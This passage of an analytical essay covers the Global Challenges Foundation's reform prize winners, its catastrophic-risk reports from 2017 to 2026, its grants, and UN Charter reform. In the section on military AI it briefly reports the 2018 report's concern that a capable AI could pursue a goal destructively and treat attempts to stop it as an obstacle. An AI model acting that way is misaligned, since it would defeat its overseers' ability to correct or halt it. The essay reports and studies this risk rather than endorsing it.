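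Samarasinghe's reform would make it easier to draft a ceiling than to impose one. The UN Environment Programme, for example, would still have no power to bind states after businesses, charities and youth groups joined its assembly. If governments also let it adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, as the ILO does, 129 of its 385 members could block a text. If all 64 companies opposed the treaty and all the non-profit and youth groups supported it, opponents would need 65 states, the same number as in an assembly of 193 states alone. Companies could not stop the treaty without support from other members. Once adopted, it would go to national governments, as ILO conventions do, and bind only those that ratified it.

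Samarasinghe might not see this as a failure. She praises the 2015 Paris Agreement for replacing the search for a uniform treaty with a more flexible arrangement that drew in cities, companies and campaigners. Her model could help carry out national pledges, and its members could embarrass governments that broke them, but it has no way to make a reluctant government pledge more.

Zanganehpour's citizens could probably agree on a ceiling first. They could draft versions of it, compare the costs in a simulator, look for terms acceptable in both rich and poor countries, and vote within months. Mayors could then apply the parts within their powers, such as rules for buildings and transport. But few mayors can close a country's coal plants or tax its petrol, and the online courts could judge only those who had opted in. The vote would show that many people supported the ceiling, but it would not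 bind countries until their governments chose to adopt it.

A petition of that size might sway elected leaders, and Zanganehpour wanted to show them how far the public's wishes differed from what they thought the public wanted. But he assumes that citizens are more willing than politicians to make sacrifices, which is not always true. In late 2018, months after he won the prize, mass protests forced the French government to abandon a planned rise in fuel tax.

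### The winners after 2018

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff have done the most with their idea. They formed a working group with the foundation's support, and it evolved into the Global Governance Forum, according to the International Environment Forum. Lopez-Claros became executive director of the Global Governance Forum, a Swiss-based non-profit foundation, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Global governance and the emergence of global institutions for the 21st Century*. The Forum existed by January 2020, when the book came out, free to read online, and Lopez-Claros and Groff gave the Forum as their affiliation.

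The Global Governance Forum calls the book the basis of its work programme and says its members work closely with the Global Challenges Foundation. Maria Ivanova, who chaired the prize jury, calls the book "the blueprint for a new global architecture" in an endorsement the Forum prints.

The prize entry only outlined its changes to the Charter, with a promise to work out the details later. The Forum has since produced a full draft, which it circulated as *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) and revised as *Second UN Charter* (2026). The drafters included Dahl, Lopez-Claros, Andreas Bummel, whose plan for a world parliament had reached the prize's semi-finals, and Joshua Lincoln, an adviser to the foundation. Experts including Hans Corell, formerly the UN's chief lawyer, reviewed the text at a two-day meeting in Berlin.

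The drafters have moved towards what governments might accept. Lopez-Claros and his co-authors had wanted to abolish the Security Council, but the Forum's summary of the newer proposals, *A Second United Nations Charter*, lists a larger and more representative council among their main elements. The veto remains the central obstacle. Bummel's organisation published *How to circumvent the veto and establish a Second UN Charter*, which addresses the view that the five permanent members would never all agree to reform. In *A Second United Nations Charter*, Lopez-Claros (2024) asks whether the world will reach its next stage through diplomacy or only after new horrors. UN members have never held the review conference that would be the first step.

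Samarasinghe later became global director of advocacy at the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grantmaking network, and now advises the foundation. Lincoln is also an adviser, so the foundation still has ties to two of its three winning projects. No UN agency has adopted Samarasinghe's four-way system of government. The UN's development work has shrunk since 2025, but mainly because the United States and other donors cut their contributions, not through the planned transfer to local organisations she had in mind.

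Zanganehpour could pursue part of his design through Swae, a company he had already founded. He named its software as a model for the tool that helps citizens write proposals, and in 2018 Swae was offering companies and cities a way to collect and develop ideas from employees, customers and residents. A company or city can decide in advance who may take part and what it will do with the results, so it avoids the hardest problems of the global version. The worldwide citizens' parliament and the online courts appear never to have got beyond the proposal stage. A Global Parliament of Mayors does exist, but it first met in The Hague in 2016, before he entered the contest, and it has no power to make law.

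## The risk reports from 2017 to 2026

The Global Challenges Foundation continued to publish surveys of catastrophic risk, with editions dated 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Over that decade, the surveys gave fewer estimates of likelihood and devoted more space to the institutions responsible for managing each danger. They also covered fewer dangers, dropping the chapter on pandemics. They came to treat artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a question of how armies make decisions, whereas the 2015 report had treated it as a possible cause of human extinction.

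The series was annual at first. It now appears every two years, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), an announcement from Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers. The foundation published the latest edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), on 15 December 2025.

### Which risks stayed on the list

The table compares four editions. A dash means that the edition has no entry or chapter of its own on that risk.

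| Risk | 2015 | 2018 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ecological collapse | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | nuclear war only | two entries | yes | yes |
| Asteroids | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Artificial intelligence | yes | yes | – | military decisions only |
| Pandemics | yes | yes | – | – |
| Supervolcanoes | yes | yes | – | – |
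| Unknown risks | yes | yes | – | – |
| Synthetic biology | yes | within other entries | – | – |
| Nanotechnology | yes | within "unknown risks" | – | – |
| Solar geoengineering | – | yes | – | – |
| Global system collapse | yes | – | – | – |
| Future bad global governance | yes | – | – | – |

The 2017 edition covered risks including climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes, according to *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017), an entry on PreventionWeb, a UN website about disasters. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) and *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) still listed pandemics and AI, so the sharp cut in the risks covered came after the 2021 edition.

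The choice between asteroids and volcanoes is hard to square with the foundation's own figures. The 2018 edition puts super-eruptions at about one every 17,000 years, and asteroid impacts large enough for a global catastrophe at about one every 120,000 years. Per century this comes to

super-eruption: 100 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 0.6 per cent

asteroid: 100 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 0.08 per cent

On these figures a super-eruption is seven times as likely. It is also less well managed. Stephen Sparks, a volcanologist at the University of Bristol, wrote in the 2018 edition that no organisation had a specific mandate to deal with super-eruptions. Astronomers had already found over 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none seemed likely to hit the Earth. Yet the foundation kept asteroids in its 2026 report and left out volcanoes. In its defence, not every super-eruption would kill a tenth of humanity,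 and nobody can stop one. But governments could store food and agree in advance on who would do what, and Sparks had asked for such a global response plan.

### From likelihoods to institutions

The 2017 edition added descriptions of the official bodies and rules that deal with the risks, and ended with articles by three scientists on climate tipping points, nuclear war and AI. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote the introduction, according to CSER's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017* (2017), a notice from the Cambridge existential risk centre he co-founded. Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, wrote about chemical and biological weapons and the treaties that ban them, according to VCDNP's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017* (2017), an announcement from her institute in Vienna.

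In 2018 the Global Challenges Foundation applied the idea to the whole report. The first half describes ten risks, and the second half has a chapter on how each is governed. For example, the epidemiologist David Heymann explains who responds to an outbreak, and Kennette Benedict of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* covers the nuclear treaties.

The 2018 edition still included numerical estimates. It gave a one-in-three chance that warming would exceed 3°C even if governments kept their Paris pledges, and reported that the median expert in a survey saw a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. It also showed how a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war would grow to 9.5 per cent over a century, the same two numbers that had embarrassed the Oxford group in 2016. This time the editors used 0.1 per cent only as an illustration, and warned that the yearly chance would probably change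 over time and that experts often dispute such estimates.

They were less careful elsewhere, writing that 15 million people would die in planes every year if dying in an air accident were as likely as 3°C of warming. Airlines carried about four billion passengers a year at the time, so a one-in-three chance of dying would mean more than a billion deaths.

The 2018 edition also kept the Oxford group's moral argument, which compares a world where everyone lives, one where a catastrophe kills 99 per cent of people, and one where it kills everyone. The editors hold that the difference between the second and third is far larger than that between the first and second, because extinction also prevents every future generation. They estimate that humanity would add at least 2,000 billion lives if it kept its present size for 10,000 years. That figure is right only if people live for about 37 years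 on average. With lives of 75 years the total is 1,000 billion, which is still enough for the argument. The 2026 edition contains no such comparison. The foundation's current definition of a global catastrophic risk, on the *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* website, mentions a threat to a large part of humanity without treating extinction separately.

The governance chapters of 2018 provide some evidence on Szombatfalvy's claim that voluntary agreements have built-in faults. Heymann explains that the International Health Regulations legally require governments to build eight basic public-health capacities and report on them every year, but many do not report, and nobody punishes them. The asteroid network is mostly voluntary outside the United States, yet observers send in their data, partly because it earns them the right to name what they find. Maria Ivanova, who chaired the New Shape Prize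 jury, points out that members of the Ramsar Convention on wetlands report close to 90 per cent of the time, although the form has more than 100 indicators and there is no penalty for failing to report. She argues that published rankings can influence governments because governments care about their reputations.

Reporting on a wetland is much easier than protecting it. Still, these cases suggest that how hard a rule is to follow matters at least as much as whether it is binding. They fit the example of the ozone layer better than they fit Szombatfalvy's case for a supranational authority.

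The requests in the 2018 report were mostly specific. Janos Pasztor, who ran a Carnegie project on geoengineering, wanted states to agree not to reflect sunlight away from the Earth until they understood the risks and had rules in place. This was urgent because one estimate put the direct cost as low as $10 billion a year, which a single country could afford. Kane pointed out that the treaty against biological weapons had no way to verify compliance. Leena Srivastava, an Indian climate-policy specialist, wanted governments to prepare for warming of 3 to 4°C as well as trying to prevent it.

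The next editions were more closely tied to the foundation's own campaign for reform. In his 2020 foreword, Jens Orback, then the foundation's executive director, described the work of Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff on a UN with binding powers. The reports still had a wide range of contributors. In 2021 they included Ben Snodin of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two physicists from Stockholm, and the list for the 2022 edition (Global Challenges Foundation, 2023) includes the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and the demographer Martin Kolk.

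By *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024), the survey had become a collection of essays. According to the foundation's press release, *Anticipating 2024*, there were twelve, concentrating on how climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction make one another worse. Water shortages can start conflicts, for instance, and rising seas can threaten nuclear plants. Contributors included Beatrice Fihn, who had led the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister. In his foreword, Orback asked for practical steps, such as getting more states to sign that treaty, and for more visionary reforms. He also wanted a greater role for civil society and for states without nuclear weapons.

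### The 2026 report, chapter by chapter

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* returned to pairing risks with institutions. Each of its five sections opens with an overview of the danger and the existing rules, followed by an expert's essay. Asteroids are the only risk for which the report gives a numerical probability. None of the seven outside authors works at a research centre for existential risk, and two of them, Johan Rockström and David Obura, also advise the foundation.

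**Earth system stability.** Rockström and Fatima Denton, who directs a UN University institute in Africa, wrote the opening essay. They report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, the limits scientists have proposed for processes such as freshwater use and ocean acidification. The count was four in the 2018 edition and six in 2024. It rose partly because of better measurement, as scientists had not yet quantified some of the boundaries in 2018. Denton and Rockström want governments to halve emissions every decade until 2050. They also want international law to protect the planetary commons, such as ice sheets and large forests, even within a country's borders.

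**Climate change.** Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo argues that governments have designed climate policy for gradual, reversible change. Temperature targets and carbon budgets assume that a little more carbon does a little more harm. That assumption fails at a tipping point, where an ice sheet or rainforest begins to shift into a new state and may not return. One change can also set off another. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the Atlantic circulation, which can dry out the Amazon.

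Milkoreit recommends early-warning systems, representation for future generations in parliaments and courts, and citizens' assemblies linked to the review of progress under the Paris Agreement. An assembly might help a government take a longer view, but it can't make a reluctant government cut emissions. She also gives no numerical odds for any of the tipping points, and the lack of such odds had troubled Szombatfalvy in 2009.

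**Ecological collapse.** Obura blames the loss of nature largely on unequal power. He argues that rich countries have exhausted much of their own land and sea and now import resources from poorer ones on terms that leave the sellers too little to develop. He wants Africa, Asia and Latin America to have a fair share of power in international bodies. He also wants local projects that serve several needs at once, and cites an assessment that found more than 70 options across biodiversity, water, food, health and climate.

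According to the overview, states have achieved only about a tenth of the hundreds of environmental targets they have agreed to, so Obura has good reason to think the present system is inadequate. But he doesn't establish that a fairer one would protect nature better. Governments that gained influence might use it to demand faster growth, as richer governments have done.

**Weapons of mass destruction.** Wilfred Wan, who directs the weapons programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes about how cyberattacks, satellites, drones and AI could turn a conventional war nuclear. In June 2025, for example, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers at airfields across the country. The raid involved no nuclear weapons, but the bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces. If Russia had seen the raid as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken those forces, it might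 have escalated.

Wan wants nuclear-armed states to tell one another which actions they would regard as escalation, set up hotlines, give advance notice and exchange information. He also proposes a body within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to review new technologies, and wants the talks to include companies such as SpaceX, whose satellites Ukraine has used in the war. These modest measures, which rivals could adopt without much trust in each other, are probably the most practical proposals in the report.

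**AI in military decision-making.** Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, writes about software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. It can fail when a situation differs from its training data or when an enemy feeds it false information, and its users often cannot see how it produced a recommendation. If both sides act as fast as these systems allow, leaders may approve a response before they understand what has happened. Garcia considers this most dangerous in nuclear command. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to doubt a computer's warning, and a faster system could give an officer in his position less time.

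Garcia calls for a permanent forum, openness about military AI, legal accountability, technical safeguards and measures to build confidence between rivals. The obstacle is getting the major military powers to agree. UN talks in Geneva include them but require consensus, so any of them can block a treaty on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly could act by a two-thirds vote, but Garcia concedes that these powers might then stay away.

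**Near-Earth asteroids.** Romana Kofler of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs describes the first real test of the asteroid warning system. A telescope in Chile reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 29 January astronomers had put its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 at 1.3 per cent. This was above the 1 per cent threshold for a formal warning, so the UN office notified every member state, and a group of space agencies considered whether to plan a mission. The chance peaked at 3.1 per cent, but further observations had cut it to 0.004 per cent by 24 February. Kofler credits international cooperation and wants states to strengthen it.

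The system worked well, but 2024 YR4 was only about 60 metres wide. On the report's scale, an object of that size could destroy a city, but only one wider than a kilometre could threaten civilisation. Astronomers have found more than 96 per cent of these larger objects. The chapter is therefore more useful as an example of good governance than as evidence of a great danger.

Three members of the foundation's staff, Eva Mineur, Anna Möller-Loswick and Anja Olin Pape, use it that way in their conclusion. They say that a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid impact mobilises the world, while no comparable mechanism exists for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, which they consider far more likely. The contrast is striking but slightly unfair. The asteroid rule triggers a warning without obliging anyone to do anything expensive, and no industry has a financial reason to oppose it. Preventing a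 collapse of the Atlantic circulation would require large emitters to change how they produce energy.

Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin Pape ask governments and funders to deal with connected risks together, obey international law even when inconvenient, support international courts, and give poorer countries more say, partly by reforming the UN Charter. They do not call for the world legislature and police force that Szombatfalvy wanted.

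### How AI became a military subject

The 2018 edition also covered military AI, but as one of two dangers. The first was weapons that kill without a human decision. The second was a system that pursues a harmless goal in a destructive way. For example, a passenger who tells an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible might arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. A far more capable system with a larger task could cause a catastrophe in the same way, and it might treat attempts to stop it as an obstacle. Five people from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, reviewed the edition's AI chapters, including the physicist Max Tegmark.

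The 2018 edition recommended more support for AI safety organisations and government grants for research into keeping advanced systems under control. It also described superintelligence as at least decades away. That timeline now looks much less certain, which makes the subject more urgent.

The reports still listed AI as a risk in 2020 and 2021, but the 2024 report had no chapter on it. The foundation explained that it had chosen three of the most significant threats of the day. It added that new technologies strengthened the case for better governance, because those who control a technology decide its impact. That reasoning holds for a missile or a surveillance camera, but not for the main concern of the 2015 and 2018 chapters, an AI system that nobody controls any longer.

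The foundation gives no explicit reason for the narrow focus in 2026. The closest it comes is a remark in the overview that efforts to govern AI mainly concern civilian uses, while the military rules remain fragmented. That is a good reason to cover military uses, especially since the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, but a poor reason to leave out everything else. States have no worldwide agreement on how companies should test or contain their most capable models, and a civilian laboratory could build a dangerous system as easily as a defence ministry.

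Garcia does discuss private companies, because armies adapt what they make. The overview also warns that people could end up watching wars they started but can't control. But the chapter doesn't mention AI systems that pursue their own goals against their makers' wishes or speed up their own development. On the report's website the chapter is titled simply "Artificial Intelligence", so a visitor could easily assume that military use is the only risk from AI.

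The foundation's interests may explain the choice better than its stated reasons do. Military AI is already the subject of UN talks, summits and draft rules, which suits an organisation that works on diplomacy. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had supplied some earlier contributors, closed in 2024. And once the foundation stopped treating extinction as a separate category of risk, it had much less reason to give AI special attention.

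### The missing pandemics

Pandemics had been among the most prominent risks in the early reports. According to the 2018 edition's chapter, which Heymann reviewed, the danger of an outbreak depends on how badly the microbe harms people, how easily it spreads, and how long it takes to cause symptoms. The chapter gives the example of the 2003 SARS outbreak, which infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. It warns that a few more international contacts, a slightly longer incubation period or a few days' delay in containing the virus could bring a similar or greater disaster, and the Covid-19 pandemic followed within two years.

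Pandemics then disappeared from the list, and neither the 2024 nor the 2026 edition explains why. The 2026 edition mentions Covid-19 only in passing, once to illustrate the value of biological research and once at the start of the asteroid chapter, as another example of a rare but catastrophic event. Its section on weapons warns that cheaper tools and wider expertise make accidents and deliberate misuse of biology more likely, but leaves out natural outbreaks, which have killed far more people than biological weapons.

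This is an odd gap for a foundation that studies how states make joint decisions. In May 2025, seven months before the report came out, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of talks. They left one of the hardest questions, how to share pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later negotiation. The foundation could have used a chapter on that bargain to test its ideas on a recent case involving a disease that had just killed millions.

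### Who reads the reports

In popular coverage of the series, IFLScience's *These Are The Nine Greatest Threats To The Future Of Humanity* reported that the foundation had announced the nine most likely ways humanity could be wiped out. This repeats the confusion of 2016, since a danger can be on the foundation's list even if it is very unlikely to cause extinction.

Much of the other attention came from people connected to the reports. Kane's institute and Rees's centre publicised the 2017 edition. In 2025 the Earth Commission, a scientific group chaired by Denton and Rockström, did the same in *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). The International Environment Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2024* (2024) praises that edition's "excellent summary articles", but Dahl, one of the foundation's prize winners, had led the forum. PreventionWeb's entry is better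 evidence that the reports reached specialists. The foundation offered the 2024 edition as a tool for decision-makers, but none of these notices mentions a government changing a policy because of a report.

The move to essays has also made the reports harder to correct. In 2016 a critic could trace the extinction statistic to its source and force a public correction, but nobody can check a call for imagination or fairer governance that way. The 2026 edition includes some testable forecasts, such as that warm-water coral reefs will probably die back over the next two decades and that the world's nuclear stockpile is about to grow, but its essays mostly argue about how states should make decisions.

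## Grants for Earth-system science, climate governance and UN reform

The Global Challenges Foundation now works largely through other organisations. In November 2026 its *Initiatives* page listed 28 current collaborators, including campaign groups, universities, think tanks and the executive office of the UN Secretary-General. The page does not list funding amounts or show which collaborators receive money and which only share work.

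The foundation's staff have divided their work into three areas: multilateralism, climate and sustainability, and common security, which covers peace, weapons and international law. The foundation doesn't sort its collaborators this way, so the table places each one by its main field, though several would fit in two rows.

| Line of work | Collaborators |
|---|---|
| Multilateralism (10) | Article 109 Coalition; Democracy Without Borders; Executive Office of the UN Secretary-General; Global Governance Forum; Igarapé Institute; Institute for Justice and Reconciliation; International Peace Institute; Plataforma CIPÓ; Stimson Center and its Global Governance Innovation Network; United Nations University Centre for Policy Research |
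| Climate and sustainability (10) | Club of Rome; Earth Commission; Exeter University; Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative; International Climate Councils Network; International Panel on Earth System Governance; ISWE Foundation; Science Panel for Global Energy Transition; Stockholm International Water Institute; Stop Ecocide Foundation |
| Common security (6) | Article 36; European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights; Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression; International Commission of Jurists; Law not War; Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) |
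| Unclear (2) | ReAct; Stockholm School of Economics |

Most of the 28 grantees study, draft or campaign for rules that would need governments' agreement. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative wants states to negotiate an end to new coal, oil and gas projects, and Stop Ecocide wants the International Criminal Court to prosecute severe environmental destruction. None works mainly on pandemics or artificial intelligence, though SIPRI studies military AI and ReAct is probably the Uppsala-based network against antibiotic resistance.

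The foundation has most recently expanded its work on common security. Its *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) describes a two-year effort to strengthen this work, on the premise that lasting security depends on upholding international law. This is why the third row includes so many lawyers. Law not War wants more states to take their disputes to the International Court of Justice. Szombatfalvy wanted a similar role for his world courts, but backed by a world police force.

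The consortium named in the title is a group of funders hosted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It received nearly 500 applications and chose 12 projects, which will share $5.44 million, or about $450,000 each. In the same announcement, Carnegie welcomed the foundation as the newest partner but did not say how much, if anything, the foundation contributed to that round.

Other sums are just as hard to find. SIPRI's annual accounts, *Årsredovisning för räkenskapsåret 2024* (2025), group SEK 71.8 million in outside project grants by type of funder. Private research bodies gave SEK 7.8 million, and funders in a residual category gave SEK 9.8 million. If the foundation's money falls in one of these two groups, it gave SIPRI at most SEK 9.8 million that year, and probably far less. One of the few published amounts is much older and smaller. According to *Five GCR grants from the Global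 Challenges Foundation*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, the foundation paid €10,000 for each of five research overviews.

An annual payout of 4 per cent of the original endowment would be SEK 20 million, or about SEK 700,000 per collaborator even if the foundation spent nothing on its own staff. Its typical grant is therefore probably modest, and most of the larger collaborators would exist without it.

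### Limits for a safe and just planet

The Earth Commission is a group of 23 natural and social scientists who estimate how far people can alter the Earth before the changes become dangerous. The foundation supported the commission's first assessment. In *Continuing support of the Earth Commission’s work* (2024), it announced a three-year grant for the second but did not give the amount. Future Earth, which hosts the commission, also lists the foundation among the funders of its Swedish office.

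The foundation is paying mainly for the commission to estimate global limits. The grant can reduce risk only if other bodies translate those limits into targets for countries, cities and companies, which must then pollute less or clear less land.

Johan Rockström, Joyeeta Gupta and colleagues published the commission's limits in *Nature* in 2023. They distinguished a safe limit, which keeps the Earth system stable, from a just limit, which also protects people from significant harm. The safe limit for global warming is 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, because several tipping points become much more likely beyond it, and the just limit is 1.0°C. They estimated that at 1.5°C more than 200 million people could face unprecedented average temperatures and more than 500 million long-term sea-level rise.

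| Part of the Earth system | Limit | Situation in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | 1.5°C safe, 1.0°C just | 1.2°C |
| Largely natural land | at least 50–60% of all land | 45–50% |
| Rivers | monthly flow altered by no more than 20% | exceeded on about a third of land |
| Groundwater | yearly use no greater than the natural refill | exceeded on nearly half of land |
| Surplus nitrogen from farming | 61 million tonnes a year safe, 57 million just | 119 million tonnes |
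| Surplus phosphorus from farming | 4.5–9 million tonnes a year | about 10 million tonnes |
| Difference in airborne particles between the hemispheres | 0.15 (optical depth) | 0.05 |

Under an eighth limit, people should leave a fifth to a quarter of every square kilometre to nature, even on farmland. Humanity had breached seven of the eight limits. The exception was the limit on the difference in airborne particles between the northern and southern hemispheres, which can disrupt the monsoons if it grows too large.

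These are useful numbers because they show how large a change would have to be. To meet the just limit for nitrogen, farmers would have to cut the surplus by

(119 − 57) / 119 ≈ 52 per cent

But the limit doesn't determine who should cut back. Dutch farmers lose a lot of nitrogen to the air and water, while many African farmers use too little fertiliser to maintain their soil. An equal cut everywhere would be absurd, and governments would have to negotiate any other division. Climate talks have usually stalled at that step.

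The limits are also an imperfect measure of catastrophic risk, the foundation's subject. None of them marks the point at which a catastrophe begins, and knowing that people have exceeded seven of the eight does not establish the probability that a tenth of humanity will die. A drained aquifer can ruin the farms above it without destabilising the rest of the planet. The warming limit is the most relevant to catastrophic risk because it is tied to tipping points, but governments had adopted the 1.5°C goal in Paris eight years before the paper came out. No treaty has adopted the stricter limit of 1.0°C. Since the world had already passed it, getting back below it would mean removing carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale.

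Global Commons Alliance's *Annual Report 2024/25* describes how the alliance and its partners translated the commission's science for different audiences. This work is necessary, but it is still some way from changing emissions or land use. The second assessment may be more useful to governments, because the commission plans to add limits for the oceans and toxic substances and to look more closely at the economics and governance of staying within the limits.

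### Forests and ice sheets as planetary commons

In January 2024, Rockström, the legal scholar Louis Kotzé and colleagues, several of them members of the Earth Commission, proposed a legal counterpart to these limits in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. International law already treats places outside any state's territory, such as the high seas and outer space, as global commons. They wanted to add planetary commons, the parts of the Earth system whose stability people everywhere depend on, even when those parts lie within national borders. The Amazon rainforest, the Greenland ice sheet and the permafrost of Siberia would qualify.

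Brazil would keep its sovereignty over its part of the Amazon but would have a duty to other countries to keep the forest functioning. Those countries would presumably have to help Brazil with the cost. This idea restates Szombatfalvy's complaint about sovereignty in scientific terms, and it faces the same political resistance. When President Emmanuel Macron of France called the Amazon fires of 2019 an international crisis, President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil accused him of a colonialist mentality.

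Greenland poses a different problem. Its ice melts mainly because of emissions elsewhere, so a duty on Greenland's own government would achieve very little. The duty would have to fall on the large emitters, which would make the idea another way of asking for a binding limit on carbon dioxide.

No treaty recognises planetary commons. The International Court of Justice came closest in July 2025, when it said in a non-binding advisory opinion that states must take care to protect the climate system from significant harm, including harm from activities on their own territory. Vanuatu led the request for the opinion, so the foundation can claim little credit for it.

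### The Climate Governance Commission

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired the Climate Governance Commission, which looked for institutions that could enforce the limits the Earth Commission estimates. Her co-chairs were Rockström and María Fernanda Espinosa, a former foreign minister of Ecuador who had presided over the UN General Assembly.

The foundation helped to create the commission, which Villars Institute's *Reshaping Global Governance to Protect Our Planet* calls an initiative of the foundation in partnership with the Global Governance Forum and the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The Forum grew out of a New Shape Prize entry. The foundation also published the commission's interim report, *Governing Our Climate Future* (2021), with a notice that the views were those of the authors.

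The Global Challenges Foundation later became one of many backers of the Climate Governance Commission. Maja Groff, one of the prize winners, convened the commission for its final report, according to the International Environment Forum's *Governing Our Planetary Emergency*. The commission's report, also titled *Governing Our Planetary Emergency* (2023), thanks at least eight organisations, including the Rockefeller Foundation and the Global Challenges Foundation, for financial or in-kind support, but does not distinguish between the two kinds of support.

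A commission of this kind has no power of its own, so it relies on its members' standing to get proposals onto the agenda of a meeting where governments decide, and it needs at least one government to take them up. In a statement issued that September, also titled *Governing our Planetary Emergency* (2023), Robinson's group aimed its proposals at two such meetings, the COP28 climate conference in Dubai and the UN's Summit of the Future the following year. The group thought the world might have only six or seven years to avert the worst.

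Its most immediate request was for the General Assembly to declare a planetary emergency and coordinate a response. It also called for more effective climate conferences and, in the longer term, a Global Environment Agency and an international court for the environment. EarthAction's *Climate Governance Commission Report and MEGA* (2023) lists further proposals, including ways to hold fossil fuel companies accountable, debt forgiveness, reform of the development banks, and carbon taxes and tariffs whose proceeds would go to poorer countries.

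Even at $10 a tonne, the proposed global carbon tax would raise about $380 billion a year, because the world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. By comparison, rich countries promised at the 2024 climate conference to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. But a global tax needs the consent of the countries that would pay most of it, and the commission had no new way to obtain that.

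None of the larger proposals has come about. COP28 produced the first agreement at such a conference to move away from fossil fuels, but the commission launched its report on 28 November 2023, two days before the conference opened and long after governments had settled their positions. The Summit of the Future did not declare a planetary emergency, and climate conferences still decide by consensus. The commission's ideas still have the support of people who already held them, including Robinson and Rockström. In November 2024 the two signed an open letter, published by the Club of Rome, calling for an overhaul of the climate conferences.

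### What the Summit of the Future decided

World leaders met in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024 and adopted the Pact for the Future. The Stimson Center (2026) counts 56 actions and 361 more detailed commitments in the Pact and its two annexes, on digital technology and future generations. It is hard to trace any sentence of the Pact to the foundation's work on UN reform or to the Climate Governance Commission.

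The most important proposal for catastrophic risk came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments, the World Health Organization, lenders and vaccine makers each responded largely on their own, and poor countries waited months for vaccines that rich ones had already bought. In 2021 Guterres suggested an emergency platform for the next global shock, and set out the details in a March 2023 policy brief. He asked for standing authority to convene it automatically when a shock was large and widespread enough.

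The platform would have operated only during a crisis and would not have been a new organisation. In another pandemic, the Secretary-General could have used it to bring together heads of government, UN agencies, development banks and companies within days, ask each for commitments, and publish whether they kept them. Even the full proposal was modest, because the platform could not have compelled a country to share vaccines. But it would have set an agreed point at which the world's institutions start to act on other dangers, similar to the one that already exists for asteroids.

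Governments accepted the general aim in Action 54 of the Pact, where they asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. They left out the part that gave the aim force, so the action sets no trigger and gives him no standing power to convene a platform. Under the action, an armed conflict is not in itself a complex global shock. A nuclear war would presumably count once it disrupted food and trade everywhere, but a crisis on the verge of nuclear war might not.

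Two other actions, 39 and 40, commit governments to reforming the Security Council and to stepping up their talks about it. The General Assembly cited both in mid-2026 when it carried the talks over to another session, according to a United Nations transcript. Its decision also lists similar decisions from each of the previous ten years.

### The votes needed to change the Charter

The summit's caution helps explain the foundation's interest in a more ambitious route. The foundation announced in *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) that it supports a campaign to call a general conference on the UN Charter under Article 109. The Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, is the only backer to have published its contribution. It pledged A$1.7 million, which Democracy Without Borders reported as one million US dollars.

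The campaign depends on the difference between calling a conference and changing the Charter. Jordan Ryan, a former UN official who now writes for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, sets out the rules in *Reviewing the UN Charter* (2026).

| Step | Votes needed | Can one permanent member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call the conference | Two thirds of the General Assembly (129 of 193 states) and any 9 of the 15 Security Council members | No |
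| Recommend a change | Two thirds of the conference, where each state has one vote | No |
| Bring the change into force | Ratification by 129 states, including all five permanent members | Yes |

The ten elected members of the Security Council could approve a conference even if all five permanent members opposed it, because approval requires only nine votes. To block it, the permanent members would need two elected members to join them in voting against it or abstaining. The permanent members also could not stop the conference from recommending an end to the veto, but they could refuse to ratify the change.

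Supporters often describe the conference as a broken promise. In *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026), the political scientist Justin Haner writes that smaller countries signed the Charter in 1945 on condition that a review conference would follow within ten years. According to the Fiker Institute's event report, *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026), Augusto Lopez-Claros, another of the prize winners, made a similar argument that 17 states accepted the Charter only because Article 109 offered a review, with the implicit promise of an end to the veto.

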